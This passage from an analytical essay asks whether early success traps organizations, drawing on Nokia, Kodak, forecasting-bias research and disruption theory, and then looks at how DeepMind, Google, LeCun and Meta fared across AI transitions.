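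According to Vuori and Huy, fear then distorted what managers told one another. Top managers, who dealt with customers and investors, feared Apple, Google and poor quarterly results. They demanded touch-screen phones quickly but did not fully explain how serious the threat was. They played it down in public, partly because Nokia also had a cannibalization problem: admitting that Symbian, its main smartphone operating system, was inferior would have hurt sales of the phones that used it.

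Middle managers had much less contact with the market and were more afraid of their superiors. People described a chairman who shouted at staff in front of their colleagues and an executive who pounded a table so hard that fruit flew off it. A manager who called a deadline impossible could lose responsibilities to someone who promised to meet it.

Many middle managers therefore promised what their superiors wanted. One recalled a supervisor telling staff to move the points on a chart so that progress looked better. Another said that a software team kept quiet about a delay because it expected a different team to announce one first. Few top managers knew enough about software to judge a prototype. One remembered that phones came out a year or two late, although people in meetings always said they were a month or two away. Managers had little reason to start a six-month repair of the operating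 system when a phone seemed nearly ready, so Nokia kept patching Symbian to suit its 40 to 50 product programs a year. One top manager called the N97 of 2009, Nokia's intended answer to the iPhone, a "total fiasco". Nokia hired a new chief executive in 2010 and agreed to use Microsoft's software the following year.

Vuori and Huy checked their conclusions by sending a summary to 331 people who had been managers at the time. Of the 37 who replied, 34 confirmed the main findings. But almost nine in ten did not reply, and a middle manager may find it easier to blame a frightening boss than to admit building bad software. Documents written before anyone knew the outcome are better evidence. They include personal notes from 2005 to 2007 that mention fear, and a 2007 consultant's report that identified a lack of courage as a problem.

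Fear alone probably doesn't explain Nokia's failure, since Vuori and Huy say Apple had a somewhat similar atmosphere under Steve Jobs. They suggest that Jobs knew the technology too well for frightened subordinates to mislead him. If so, the lack of software knowledge among Nokia's top managers may have mattered as much as the fear.

*Who Killed Nokia?*, published by INSEAD Knowledge, rejects three common explanations for Nokia's failure: that it was technically inferior to Apple, that it was complacent, and that its leaders failed to see the iPhone coming. The study has good evidence against the third, but some of its findings fit the first two rather well. Managers described Nokia's Symbian operating system as antiquated. Nokia's leaders had foreseen the change, but many of the people who had to build the response had not, and several middle managers had dismissed the iPhone as a bad phone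 because it lacked the latest radio technology.

### Failed foresight or a sensible retreat?

A company can also decide, for good reasons, not to follow a change. It may instead harvest its business, which means collecting the profits while they last and spending little on the business or a successor. In the example above, an incumbent whose rival has already launched earns 40 by harvesting and 35 by following. From outside, a company that harvests looks the same as one that never noticed the new product. Bankruptcy or a lost market is therefore poor evidence of a mistake, because the owners could still have made more money than they would have by following.

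Dated internal forecasts can show whether managers saw the change coming, and spending can show how they chose to respond. A company harvesting a declining business stops buying factories for the old product, shrinks its workforce in step with sales and pays out the cash. Kodak instead spent heavily on digital technology for decades and was still starting a new printer business when it ran out of money. It came closest to a sensible retreat in the mid-1990s, when film was still very profitable. Fisher and his finance chief discussed a merger or sale with Xerox, Intel, Hewlett-Packard and others but found no buyer.

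Before 2010, Nokia's leaders were demanding new phones as fast as they could get them, so the company was not deliberately running down its smartphone business for cash. It chose to leave the business later. *Regulating Top Managers' Emotions During Strategy Making* (Vuori and Huy, 2022) describes how Nokia changed from a maker of mobile phones to a supplier of networks between 2007 and 2013. *Nokia had to weed out a culture of fear* (2018) reports that the board had top managers develop many options instead of defending one, and drew their attention to data that conflicted with their instincts. Nokia compared alternatives before selling the phone business to Microsoft, which makes it easier to argue that the sale was a deliberate choice.

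A manager can have an accurate forecast and still make the wrong decision by leaving it out of the calculation. In the example, a manager who compares the new product's 90 with today's 100 will reject it, but if a rival is coming, the right comparison is with 40. Kodak's leaders may have made this mistake when they judged digital projects against film profits that their own company expected to disappear. Checking this would require the financial case for each rejected project, especially the film sales it assumed if Kodak did nothing and Sony went ahead.

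## How much of the pattern is luck or the choice of cases

Even if Kodak's files showed that its leaders had compared digital projects with the wrong figure, Kodak would still be a single company, and people write about it because it failed. A skeptic can explain stories like this without supposing that success does any harm. Major technical changes are hard to foresee, so most organizations that foresaw one will miss the next, just as most organizations miss any given change.

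If 100 organizations each had a 20 percent chance of foreseeing any given AI transition, regardless of what they did before, about 20 would foresee the first and about 16 of those would miss the next. Someone looking for early leaders that missed the next transition would find those 16, and could probably also find a statement by a manager at each one that looks mistaken in hindsight. But each of the 80 organizations that missed the first transition would also have an 80 percent chance of missing the next. Few people write about these organizations because they were never ahead.

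Luck could also explain why no firm led two generations in a row of the machines that print chips. If ten equally capable firms had competed for each generation, the chance that no leader repeated in any of the four successions would have been 0.9⁴, or 66 percent. Real leaders have money and customers, which might help them repeat more often than that, but four successions are too few to tell. Adner and Kapoor's yearly figures are better evidence because they compare established firms with otherwise similar newcomers. The established firms had roughly half the newcomers' market share.

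### The comparison that would reveal a trap

Foreseeing one AI transition is a handicap only if organizations that did so are worse at foreseeing the next than comparable organizations that missed the first. Comparable organizations are hard to find, because those that foresee a transition usually differed from the others beforehand. They may have been more skilled, or just more willing to make bold predictions.

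An example with 1,000 forecasters shows how much boldness can explain. Of these, 800 are careful. They predict a transition 20 percent of the time when one is coming and 2 percent of the time when none is. The other 200 are bold, and they predict one 60 percent of the time when one is coming and 50 percent of the time when none is. Forecasters never change type, and their last result doesn't affect their next prediction, so success doesn't make anyone's forecasts worse in this example.

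| | Careful | Bold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the last transition | 160 | 120 | 280 |
| Missed the last transition | 640 | 80 | 720 |
| Called both the last and the next | 32 | 72 | 104 |
| Missed the last but called the next | 128 | 48 | 176 |

Bold forecasters are 20 percent of the total but 43 percent of the 280 winners. Only 104 of the winners call the next transition, so 63 percent of them miss it. Of the 720 others, 76 percent miss it, so the winners' high miss rate doesn't by itself show that their forecasting got worse.

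The winners' main weakness is false alarms. When no transition is coming, they announce one about 23 percent of the time, compared with about 12 percent for all forecasters. If a transition comes in one year out of ten, a winner will be wrong in about 27 percent of years and a forecaster who missed the last transition in about 14 percent. The winners would have the better record only if transitions came in more than about 55 percent of years.

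Luck and boldness can therefore explain why past winners are often inaccurate and usually miss the next transition. If success itself were harmful, winners would do worse at the next transition than comparable forecasters who missed the last one, and luck and boldness can't explain that difference.

A crude comparison can also hide real harm. Suppose success made every winner a quarter less likely to call the next transition, so that careful winners called it 15 percent of the time and bold winners 45 percent. Winners as a group would then miss it 72 percent of the time, still less often than the others, who miss it 76 percent of the time. The harm would appear only if we compared bold winners, who miss 55 percent of the time, with bold forecasters who had not won, who miss 40 percent.

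The opposite mistake is possible when transitions call for different kinds of expertise. Suppose half of 1,000 forecasters specialize in game-playing programs and half in language. Each has a 40 percent chance of predicting a transition in their own specialty and a 10 percent chance of predicting one in the other. After a transition in games, 80 percent of the forecasters who predicted it are games specialists. This group of successful forecasters misses a later transition in language 84 percent of the time, against 72 percent for everyone else. Their earlier success didn't cause the difference, because games specialists were just as likely to miss the language transition without it. DeepMind's case may be similar if it doubted language models before it had any success at Go.

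### Why a correct bold call can be a bad sign

Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that an accurate prediction of an extreme event can indicate poor forecasting ability. They derive this from a formal model and check it against two laboratory experiments and a survey of professional economists. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* summarizes the reasoning. Extreme outcomes are rare, so managers who use all the available information seldom predict them. People who overreact to a signal predict them more often, so they are more likely to be right when one happens.

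Suppose two forecasters predict how far a new product's sales will be from the average, measured in standard deviations. Both see a market test that gives the true figure plus a random error, which is typically as large as the real differences between products. The sensible forecaster predicts half the test result, which is the best prediction because an extraordinary result is probably part luck. The excitable forecaster predicts the whole result. A hit is a product with sales at least 2 standard deviations above average. If a product turns out to be 2.5 above, the excitable forecaster will have predicted a hit about 69 percent of the time, and the sensible one about 7 percent. But the excitable forecaster's typical error is about 40 percent larger, and he or she predicts a hit for 8 percent of all products when only about 2 percent become one.

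The professional forecasts came from a Wall Street Journal survey of economists. In the interview *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, Denrell (2013) says that the analyst who correctly predicted the most unusual outcomes, six of them, had the worst overall record. That analyst's forecasts were off by 41.5 percent, compared with an average of 17.4 percent for the others. The economists whose forecasts were closest to conventional wisdom were the most accurate.

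The economist Sung Won Sohn was among the few to predict high inflation when the consensus forecast was low. Sohn credited a visit to a California jeans maker that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two preceding periods. People who made wild but successful bets in the laboratory were also, on average, the worst predictors.

The survey data are thin, covering three years of quarterly forecasts according to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*. A hostile post on the markets blog Daily Speculations gives the period as mid-2002 to mid-2005 and criticizes Denrell and Fang for not using more, or more recent, data. According to the post, they defined an extreme outcome as one more than 20 percent above or below the average prediction. Forecasters' success with these outcomes had a correlation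 of 0.53 with their average error.

The blogger objects that a correlation like this would arise by chance, since people who stray far from the average forecast will naturally have large errors. That describes the mechanism fairly, but Denrell and Fang are claiming more or less the same thing. The objection is a stronger argument against using the correlation as evidence for a success trap. Denrell and Fang compared forecasters with one another, so the correlation can't show whether a correct call made anyone a worse forecaster.

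It is also unclear how far the result extends from inflation to technology. Economists all see much the same public statistics, so their average forecast is hard to beat. An AI laboratory may have experimental results that nobody else has seen, and its bold prediction could be a sensible use of them. Denrell distinguishes activities such as sprinting, in which a winner must have skill, from stock trading, in which results vary greatly for reasons other than skill. He groups start-ups with stock trading, and thinks that even two successful bold predictions are more likely to be a fluke than a sign of competence.

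The same reasoning makes some famous misses look better. Denrell points out that people who expected Elvis Presley or the Beatles to fail probably judged sensibly from the evidence they had. Someone who predicted that either would outsell every other artist would have been right without good grounds. Polaroid's managers in 1993 might deserve some leniency for the same reason.

### How the choice of occasions favors exaggeration

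People usually start checking forecasts after something dramatic has happened. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, for example, newspapers sought out the economists who had predicted it and credited them with superior ability. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated 10,000 cases to show how this affects comparisons between forecasters. Each outcome was the sum of a predictable part and random variation. A "perfect" forecaster knew the predictable part and forecast exactly that. An "extremist" knew it too but always added 2.5. A third knew nothing about the individual case and always predicted the long-run average.

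| Forecaster | Average error in all cases | Average error in the highest 5 percent of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Long-run average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

A forecaster who makes extreme predictions is by far the worst overall but the best when judged only on the most extreme outcomes. Forecasters who expect to be judged this way have a reason to exaggerate. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that someone who predicts a disaster gets credit if it happens, while nobody checks the forecast if it doesn't.

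A list of organizations that foresaw deep learning or language models has the same defect, because people compile it after those methods have succeeded. Lerch and colleagues show that sorting cases by what the forecaster predicted avoids the problem. For AI transitions, this would mean collecting every method an organization announced as the next main one, including those that failed.

### Evidence that success makes forecasts worse

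Studies of earnings forecasts come closer to testing whether past success does harm, because the same people make forecasts every few months. In *Does Past Success Lead Analysts to Become Overconfident?* (2006), Hilary and Menzly found that stock analysts who had predicted earnings more accurately than the median analyst over the previous four quarters tended to be less accurate and further from the consensus in their next forecast. Hilary and Menzly argue that analysts credit a short run of success to their own ability, become overconfident and rely too much on their own judgment.

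Luck alone doesn't explain this very well. Analysts who had merely been lucky should return to average accuracy, and they would have no obvious reason to move away from their colleagues' forecasts. Boldness doesn't explain it either. If Denrell's economists are typical, people who stay near the consensus tend to be more accurate in general, though not at predicting extreme events. A group selected for accuracy should therefore contain fewer bold forecasters than usual.

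Hilary and Hsu (2011), in *Endogenous overconfidence in managerial forecasts*, found a similar pattern among managers predicting their own companies' earnings. According to a summary from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, they used 5,768 forecasts issued between 1994 and 2007. When a manager's run of accurate forecasts was one standard deviation longer, the error in the next forecast rose by 14 percent of the median error. Managers on a good run also made forecasts that were more precise and further from the analysts' consensus.

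Investors seem to have noticed. For the same increase in a manager's run of success, the sensitivity of the share price to a revised forecast fell by about 40 percent of its median, and the sensitivity of analysts' reactions fell by more than 50 percent of its median.

According to the same summary, Hilary and Hsu claim that successful managers issue worse forecasts than their own skill would suggest, but not necessarily worse forecasts than other managers. A manager whose usual error is 8 cents might be off by 9.4 cents after a good run and still beat a colleague who is usually off by 10. Success does harm these managers' forecasts, and this fits the definition of a trap if they are compared with equally skilled managers who had a less fortunate year. But it is not a reason to prefer the forecasts of managers who have usually been wrong.

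A short record can also make success seem to harm accuracy when it has no effect. If a manager is accurate in three of six quarters, or 50 percent, setting aside one accurate quarter leaves only two of five, or 40 percent, so the manager seems to do worse in the rest of the record. Researchers who estimate a person's skill from the same few forecasts have to correct for this bias. It would not explain the managers' greater precision or their distance from the consensus, which are better evidence of overconfidence.

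It is hard to say how this would apply to an organization that correctly predicted an AI transition. Hilary and Hsu found that overconfidence rises and falls, and that a bad forecast can reduce it. Managers who predict earnings may get that correction within months, but people who were right about a major technical change may have to wait years for it, which gives overconfidence longer to do damage. But an organization's bet on a technology also involves many people and much argument, which might restrain a single overconfident leader.

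Optimism after success can also be useful. The strategy+business article *How a CEO's High-Octane Optimism Can Fuel Success* describes a 2013 working paper by Hilary, Hsu and Benjamin Segal, in which managers who had become upbeat after solid results set higher goals and achieved them. Managers can work harder to make a forecast about their own company come true, unlike a forecast of inflation. A laboratory's prediction about its own next method is also partly a plan, so overconfidence might make the laboratory judge the field less accurately but work harder to make its method succeed.

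### Success also brings money

Success also brings advantages that can offset any harm it does. A firm that foresaw the last transition usually has more money and finds it easier to hire. Denrell, Liu and Maslach (2022), in *Underdogs and One-hit Wonders*, give an example with equal numbers of strong and weak competitors. At the first attempt, strong competitors succeed 60 percent of the time and weak ones 40 percent. Success brings resources that raise these chances to 70 and 59.5 percent at the next attempt, while failure lowers them to 50 and 30 percent. These figures imply that competitors who succeed at the first attempt succeed at the second about 66 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for those who fail at the first.

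If real organizations worked like this, a past winner that did only as well as everyone else would be performing badly for its resources. Google, for example, could do well by the standard of the whole industry and still do badly for a company with its money. Comparing winners with typical organizations that missed the last change tests whether success does more harm than good overall. To test whether success makes people use their resources worse, the winners have to be compared with equally rich organizations that missed the change.

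One can also infer less from a winner's later failure than one might expect. In the same example, a competitor that succeeds and then fails still has a 53 percent chance of being one of the strong ones, slightly above the 50 percent chance it had before either attempt. One that fails twice has a 32 percent chance. An early success followed by failure can be a worse sign than two failures, but only where success and failure affect strong competitors more than weak ones.

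Denrell and colleagues found some real cases in which success after a setback was especially impressive. Canadian ice hockey players who reached the National Hockey League without being selected for the country's junior league scored more points and earned more than players who had been selected. An organization that missed one AI transition but foresaw the next, without the money it could have made from the first, may deserve similar credit.

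Luck can also make survivors look wise. If 1,000 organizations each have a 20 percent chance of correctly predicting any given transition, about eight will predict three in a row even if they are no better at it than the rest. Deloitte's *You should be so lucky* describes a study of more than 25,000 companies over 45 years, in which researchers could distinguish the performance of fewer than 350 from random variation. Companies needed at least ten years in the top 10 percent to stand out. AI has had only a handful of transitions, and few laboratories have been present for all of them, so no laboratory's record of predictions is long enough to meet a standard like that.

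### How often incumbents really fail

A broader test would start with a list of innovations and ask who introduced them. Chandy and Tellis (2000) did this in *The Incumbent's Curse?* because they distrusted the existing evidence. Most of it came from studies of single, rather specialized products, such as photolithographic aligners, medical imaging machines and office telephone exchanges. The few studies that covered several products chose them for convenience, and most of the studies relied on American data.

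Chandy and Tellis studied radical innovations in consumer durables and office products, 93 of them according to their working-paper summary. They asked what share came from incumbents, whether incumbency or size mattered more, and whether the pattern varied between countries and over time. They defined a radical innovation as a product that uses a substantially different core technology and gives customers substantially greater benefits, and an incumbent as a firm that made and sold the previous generation of products. They concluded that the conventional wisdom about an incumbent's curse "may not always be valid".

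If incumbents produce a sizable share of radical innovations, that weakens the claim that they almost never produce the next big thing. But that share isn't quite the right measure of whether success traps a firm, because there are usually far more outsiders than incumbents. Suppose an industry has 10 incumbents and 1,000 potential entrants, and incumbents introduce 30 of 100 radical innovations. Most innovations come from outsiders, which fits the idea of an "incumbent's curse", yet the average incumbent has introduced 3 and the average outsider 0.07. A given incumbent is then about 43 times more likely to innovate than a given outsider. Reporters who notice only that new leaders tend to come from outside will draw the wrong conclusion about how success affects a firm.

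It is also possible for one company to introduce a technology and another to benefit from it. Sood and Tellis cite liquid-crystal displays, which Optel introduced and Samsung later used to become the market leader. They also found that technologies improve in irregular spurts. Gas-discharge lighting lost its lead to arc-discharge lighting, then improved sharply after almost 20 years and overtook it again. A forecaster who dismissed gas discharge early in that period would have seemed right for years before being proved wrong.

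Even a company that forecasts correctly may wait a long time for sales to grow. Chandy and Tellis cite research finding that sales of new products took an average of 17.7 years to begin rising steeply for products introduced before the Second World War, and 5.8 years for later ones. An incumbent can survive such a wait on profits from older products. Many outsiders lack such profits, and people forget the ones that ran out of money.

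Some evidence suggests that success affects firms' willingness to attempt radical innovation more than their ability to achieve it. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Succeed with Radical Innovation* reports a working paper by J.P. Eggers and Aseem Kaul, who found that incumbents were more likely than smaller firms to pursue new technological opportunities, and more likely to succeed. But capable firms have little incentive to change while they are thriving, even though they would have a good chance of succeeding. An incumbent could therefore innovate more than the average outsider but less than it would have if its existing business had been doing worse. A count of who introduced each innovation would not reveal this success trap.

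### Seventy-seven cases of disruption

Clayton Christensen's theory of disruptive innovation is probably the best-known explanation of why leading firms fail. According to the theory, incumbents keep improving their products until they offer more than most customers need. A competitor then enters with something simpler or cheaper, improves it and takes the market, while the incumbents fail to respond even though they could. Christensen and Michael Raynor illustrated the theory with dozens of cases in two books.

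In *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (2015), Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh asked experts on each of 77 of these cases whether the theory fitted. They kept the experts anonymous to encourage frank answers. Tuck School of Business' *Deflating Disruption Theory* gives the number of experts as 79. Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015) lists the results:

| Element of the theory | Cases that had it | Share of 77 |
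|---|---|---|
| Incumbents were improving their products along an established path | 53 | 69% |
| The improvements went beyond what customers needed | 17 | 22% |
| Incumbents could have responded but did not | 47 | 61% |
| Incumbents floundered because of the disruption | 48 | 62% |
| All four | 7 | 9% |

The 9 percent that critics often quote does not measure how often incumbents fall into a trap. Only 17 cases involved products that had exceeded customers' needs, so no more than 17 could have had all four elements. An organization can miss a transition whether or not its customers wanted a better version of the old product.

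The last two elements, that incumbents failed to use an ability they had and that they floundered as a result, matter more here. The counts imply that between 18 and 47 of the cases had both. In 29 cases the incumbents did not flounder as a result, even though Christensen and Raynor had chosen these cases to illustrate disruption. In *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation*, King acknowledges that the sample is not random and says it favors the theory. The failure rate among incumbents in general is therefore probably lower than 62 percent, but these data don't show by how much.

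The experts often pointed to causes that have little to do with managers' beliefs or past success. King and Baatartogtokh mention the costs of older commitments, many competitors arriving at once, and changes in economies of scale and social conditions. For example, a company with large pension obligations may lose to a newer rival even if both saw the change at the same time.

Defenders of the theory have some reasonable replies. Digitopoly describes King and Baatartogtokh's reading of it as very literal and draws a more cautious conclusion from their results. A theory can identify a real danger even if most examples lack one of its four parts, just as a disease can be real even if few patients have every symptom. King doesn't call the theory worthless either. Christensen repeatedly argued that it could be tested only by comparing it with many historical cases, which King and Baatartogtokh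 tried to do.

Historical cases can test a theory only if its supporters decide beforehand what counts as a success for it. King notes that Christensen later reclassified the iPhone as disruptive to personal computers rather than to other phones. On that view, Nokia would not be a case of disruption by the iPhone, even though its decline looks like an obvious example of an incumbent missing a change. AI transitions present the same difficulty, because the number of misses depends on where one draws the boundaries.

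Better evidence for the success trap comes from Audia and colleagues' experiment, in which students ran a simulated phone company. Chance decided who got good advice, so the students who succeeded early were not bolder or more skilled to begin with. Nor did anyone choose them for study because they later failed. Luck and the choice of cases therefore can't easily explain why they persisted more than the others. But persistence was always a mistake in that game, whereas some real managers who persist turn out to be right.

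## AI labs that led one transition and lagged in the next

Researchers cannot assign early success to AI laboratories at random, the way Audia and colleagues did with their students, so explanations of a laboratory's record have to rely on documents, interviews and the order of events. Several causes often fit the same facts, but for Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI there is enough evidence to judge some causes more likely than others.

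### DeepMind's doubts about language

DeepMind first became known for programs that played video games. In 2015 it reported that one program design had learned 49 Atari games from only the screen image and the score, and reached at least 75 percent of a professional tester's score on more than half of them. AlphaGo followed in 2016, and in 2019 a DeepMind program reached the highest league of human players in StarCraft II. These programs learned largely by acting, and Hassabis thought any intelligent machine would have to learn that way.

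Hassabis later gave Mallaby two reasons for having doubted language models. One was the grounding problem. An AI system of the 1990s might store the statement that a dog has legs, but it could not connect the word "legs" to the pixels in a picture of a dog. Hassabis reasoned that a machine could learn a great deal by reading all of Wikipedia, but not what it feels like to pick up a glass. He now thinks language is more grounded than he had assumed, because the people who rate a model's answers have experienced the world and pass some of that experience on to the model.

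Human ratings are probably a small part of the explanation. GPT-3 could already do many tasks in 2020 without any training on them. People who had experienced the world also wrote the text it learned from, and there was far more of this text than there were ratings.

Hassabis's other reason was the variety of human experience. He said that a few years earlier he would have guessed that it took something like 10⁵⁰ bits of information to describe everything people might do. The internet has about 1.4 × 10¹³ words, which would be almost none of that information. When models trained on internet text handled most of what people asked, Hassabis concluded that human behavior is less varied than he had thought. But he may have been right about the variety and underestimated how much a model can generalize from a small sample of it, since a model that generalizes doesn't need an example of every behavior.

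DeepMind's leaders also looked down on scaling. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Mallaby's biography, quotes a passage in which Hassabis and his colleagues dismiss OpenAI's work as "all brute force and no intelligence". The reviewer thinks DeepMind fell behind for a while because it underestimated scaling around 2019.

DeepMind dropped this attitude before ChatGPT was released. In December 2021 it published Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, compared with 175 billion for GPT-3. In May 2022 one of its researchers, Nando de Freitas, wrote in a post, "It's all about scale now!" (quoted in Marcus, 2025, *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*). DeepMind's earlier belief may have delayed its large language models by a year or two, but it doesn't explain why Google had no popular chat assistant in 2022.

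Other parts of Google had never shared DeepMind's belief. Google researchers invented the transformer, and one of them, Noam Shazeer, left in 2021 after the company declined to release a chatbot he had helped build. A chatbot also threatened Google's search advertising. The belief therefore best explains why DeepMind was slow, but incentives better explain why Google was.

Success at games probably did not create DeepMind's belief, since the business plan that rejected the language hypothesis came before any of its famous programs, but it may have made the belief easier to keep. Testing this would require knowing which language projects DeepMind's researchers proposed from 2016 to 2019 and why its leaders turned them down. Chance is also hard to rule out, because few laboratories were betting heavily on language in 2018 and missing it was normal.

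### The lag in coding agents

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab, and put Hassabis in charge. The merged lab took the lead with Gemini 3 in November 2025. In Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race*, Mallaby calls it a big surprise that Google and Hassabis "counterpunched so effectively", and says people had underestimated how competitive Hassabis was. The article also credits Google's cash, which let DeepMind's scientists worry less about revenue.

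In April 2026, Gemini still shared first place with models from OpenAI and Anthropic on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to 虎嗅网's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026). In May, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the next major model would arrive in June. That model never came out, as Mills (2026) reports in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*. Google released only its smaller and cheaper Flash models, and by August the best of these ranked behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese laboratories.

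Three DeepMind engineers, speaking anonymously to Nolan, blamed the delays on a failure to prioritize coding. One dated the mistake to the summer of 2025 and said it took months to notice, after which the effort to catch up "becomes political". A Google spokesperson replied that the delayed model was in testing, work on the next generation had begun, and teams were now focused on coding and agents.

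The engineers had some reason to blame their managers' priorities rather than their own work. Google was also losing people. In one week in June, Shazeer, who had returned and was helping lead Gemini, left for OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left for Anthropic. Staff complained of burnout and 60-hour weeks. Google said people in the industry regularly move between companies.

Still, test results support the engineers' account. On a test of command-line work, Google's best full-size model of early 2026 scored about 4 percent. Its successor, released about seven months later, scored 57 percent, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). A company that lacked the ability to train such a model would probably have improved more slowly, so the earlier score seems to reflect a lack of effort more than a lack of ability.

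The reason Google didn't try sooner is less clear. It may have fallen into a success trap, because it was putting its effort into search and chat, where it already had products and hundreds of millions of users. Micah Hill-Smith, a co-founder of Artificial Analysis, pointed to incentives, telling Nolan that having the best model is "pretty existential" for OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas Google also has its own chips, cloud service and applications and could do well without it. Henderson and Clark's theory of architectural knowledge fits less well. It would apply if Google had failed to combine its language models, expertise in reinforcement learning and many programmers, but nobody has described such a failure. Records of how Google divided its chips and staff between chat and coding in 2025 would help to distinguish these explanations.

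### New leadership and Gemini 4

On August 5, 2026, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind and became its chairman. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* reports that he also became chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the lab's chief technology officer, took over daily operations and now reports to Pichai. Jeff Dean, Google's longtime chief scientist, left with three other well-known researchers to start a company.

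Hassabis wrote to staff that he wanted time to focus on "the big picture". Engineers told Nolan that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California. Google's spokesperson disputed this and said the lab would keep its own leadership and control of its research.

Eight weeks later Google introduced Argon, the first Gemini 4 model. The announcement, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), lists "real-world coding" first among the model's uses. Argon caught up with OpenAI's best model on the Artificial Analysis index. Mills also cites a Bloomberg report, which Google called inaccurate, that some Google employees had found Argon's performance lacking in internal tests.

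Google improved again on October 28 with Carbon, which ranked first overall and second on coding agents, an area where Google had "historically underperformed", according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). A third model, Neon, ranked third overall on November 18, behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. But it scored 59 on coding agents, against 58 for Fable 5.2, in Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

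Users' preferences match the test results. On Arena, a site where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, Carbon and Argon took the top two places in the week to November 15, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026).

Google probably made most of the important decisions behind this recovery while Hassabis was still chief executive, since it had said before the leadership change that it was already training Gemini 4. The change may have helped Google release models faster.

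### LeCun's case against language models

Yann LeCun was right about neural networks long before most researchers. His 1987 doctoral thesis proposed an early form of backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how to adjust a network's weights. At Bell Labs he developed convolutional networks, which look for the same small patterns across an image. Smith (2025) reports in *The rise of Yann LeCun, the 65-year-old NYU professor* that machines using his system at one point read 10 to 20 percent of all checks in the United States. In 2013 he became the founding director of Facebook's AI research laboratory, FAIR.

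LeCun does not think language models will lead to human-level intelligence. One reason is that people rarely write down what everyone knows, such as that a cup falls when they let go of it. In talks, he has estimated how much data a child takes in through sight. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 2 megabytes a second, for a total of about 10¹⁴ bytes. That is about as much data as all the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun made the same comparison in Paris in July.

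Much of what a child sees is repetitive, so the bytes are not equally informative. LeCun has replied that repetition is useful, because a system can learn only from data that contains regularities.

LeCun also argues that a system has to predict what its actions will do in order to act sensibly. He calls the part that does this a world model. It takes the current state of the world and an imagined action, and predicts the next state. A system with a good world model can compare several plans before trying any of them. In Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he says that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the outcome of their actions, and that this might make them dangerous.

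LeCun argues that predicting the next word is a poor way to learn a world model. Text has a limited set of possible next words, but a video can continue in countless ways that differ in unimportant details, such as how each leaf on a tree moves. He therefore wants systems to predict an abstract summary of what comes next. As evidence, he points out that a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, yet nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere under all conditions.

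One of LeCun's earlier arguments has not held up. In 2023 he argued that a language model's errors accumulate, because each token (a word or part of a word) may take the answer off course. If each token has a chance e of doing so, an answer of n tokens has a (1 − e)ⁿ chance of staying correct. When e is 0.1 percent, this chance is 37 percent for 1,000 tokens and about 1 in 22,000 for 10,000. But Artificial Analysis found that Gemini 4 Argon used an average of 62,000 tokens per task. The formula applies only if a model can't recover from a mistake, and reasoning models often detect their errors and backtrack.

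### What language-model systems have done since

By late 2026, AI systems based on language models had solved some of the hardest problems in mathematics. De Toffoli and Duede list several in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. In May an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem followed in September, and hundreds of answers to other open questions came in October. On November 20 Levent Alpöge announced an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which many mathematicians consider the most important problem in their field.

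De Toffoli and Duede are not impressed, because they think a proof should give people insight. Their view of what mathematics is for is reasonable, but it doesn't give us grounds to doubt that the systems can solve very hard problems.

LeCun accepts part of this. In October, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆* (2026), he said that language models excel at coding and mathematics, which he describes as tasks with predictable sequences, but not at understanding the physical world. The distinction has some merit, because a coding agent can run a program to see whether it works, and a proof checker can quickly reject a bad step. When mistakes are easy to catch and do little harm, a system can try many things without predicting the results very well, but a car can't learn to drive in traffic that way.

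But "predictable sequences" is a poor description of a proof that mathematicians had failed to find for more than 160 years. The achievements make it hard to argue that language models only imitate reasoning, but they don't show that these models can act competently in a kitchen or on a busy road. Systems that can do research might work out for themselves what the physical world requires, perhaps by designing the world models LeCun wants. If they do, he could be right about what language models lack but wrong that they are a dead end.

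LeCun's doubts seem to come more from belief than self-interest. He now runs AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion to develop world models, so he has a financial reason to defend them. But he held the same view at Meta, where he lost influence because of it. His experience may have shaped the belief, since his great success came from work on images. He has never doubted neural networks themselves, and in 2022 he publicly mocked Marcus for writing that deep learning was hitting a wall.

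It is too early to say whether he has cognitive inertia. He has suggested that world models may take about a decade to mature, so they can't yet be judged a failure. A dated list of the things he expected language models to be unable to do would show whether he becomes less confident when they do them.

### Meta fell behind with the right bet

Meta did not share LeCun's doubts. FAIR released the first Llama language model in 2023, and a separate product group built the later versions. Huang reports in *Meta Nears Release of New AI Model After Performance Hiccups* that Llama 3 won much praise from developers in 2024. Its successor was late, and during development it performed worse than Meta had hoped, particularly on reasoning and mathematics.

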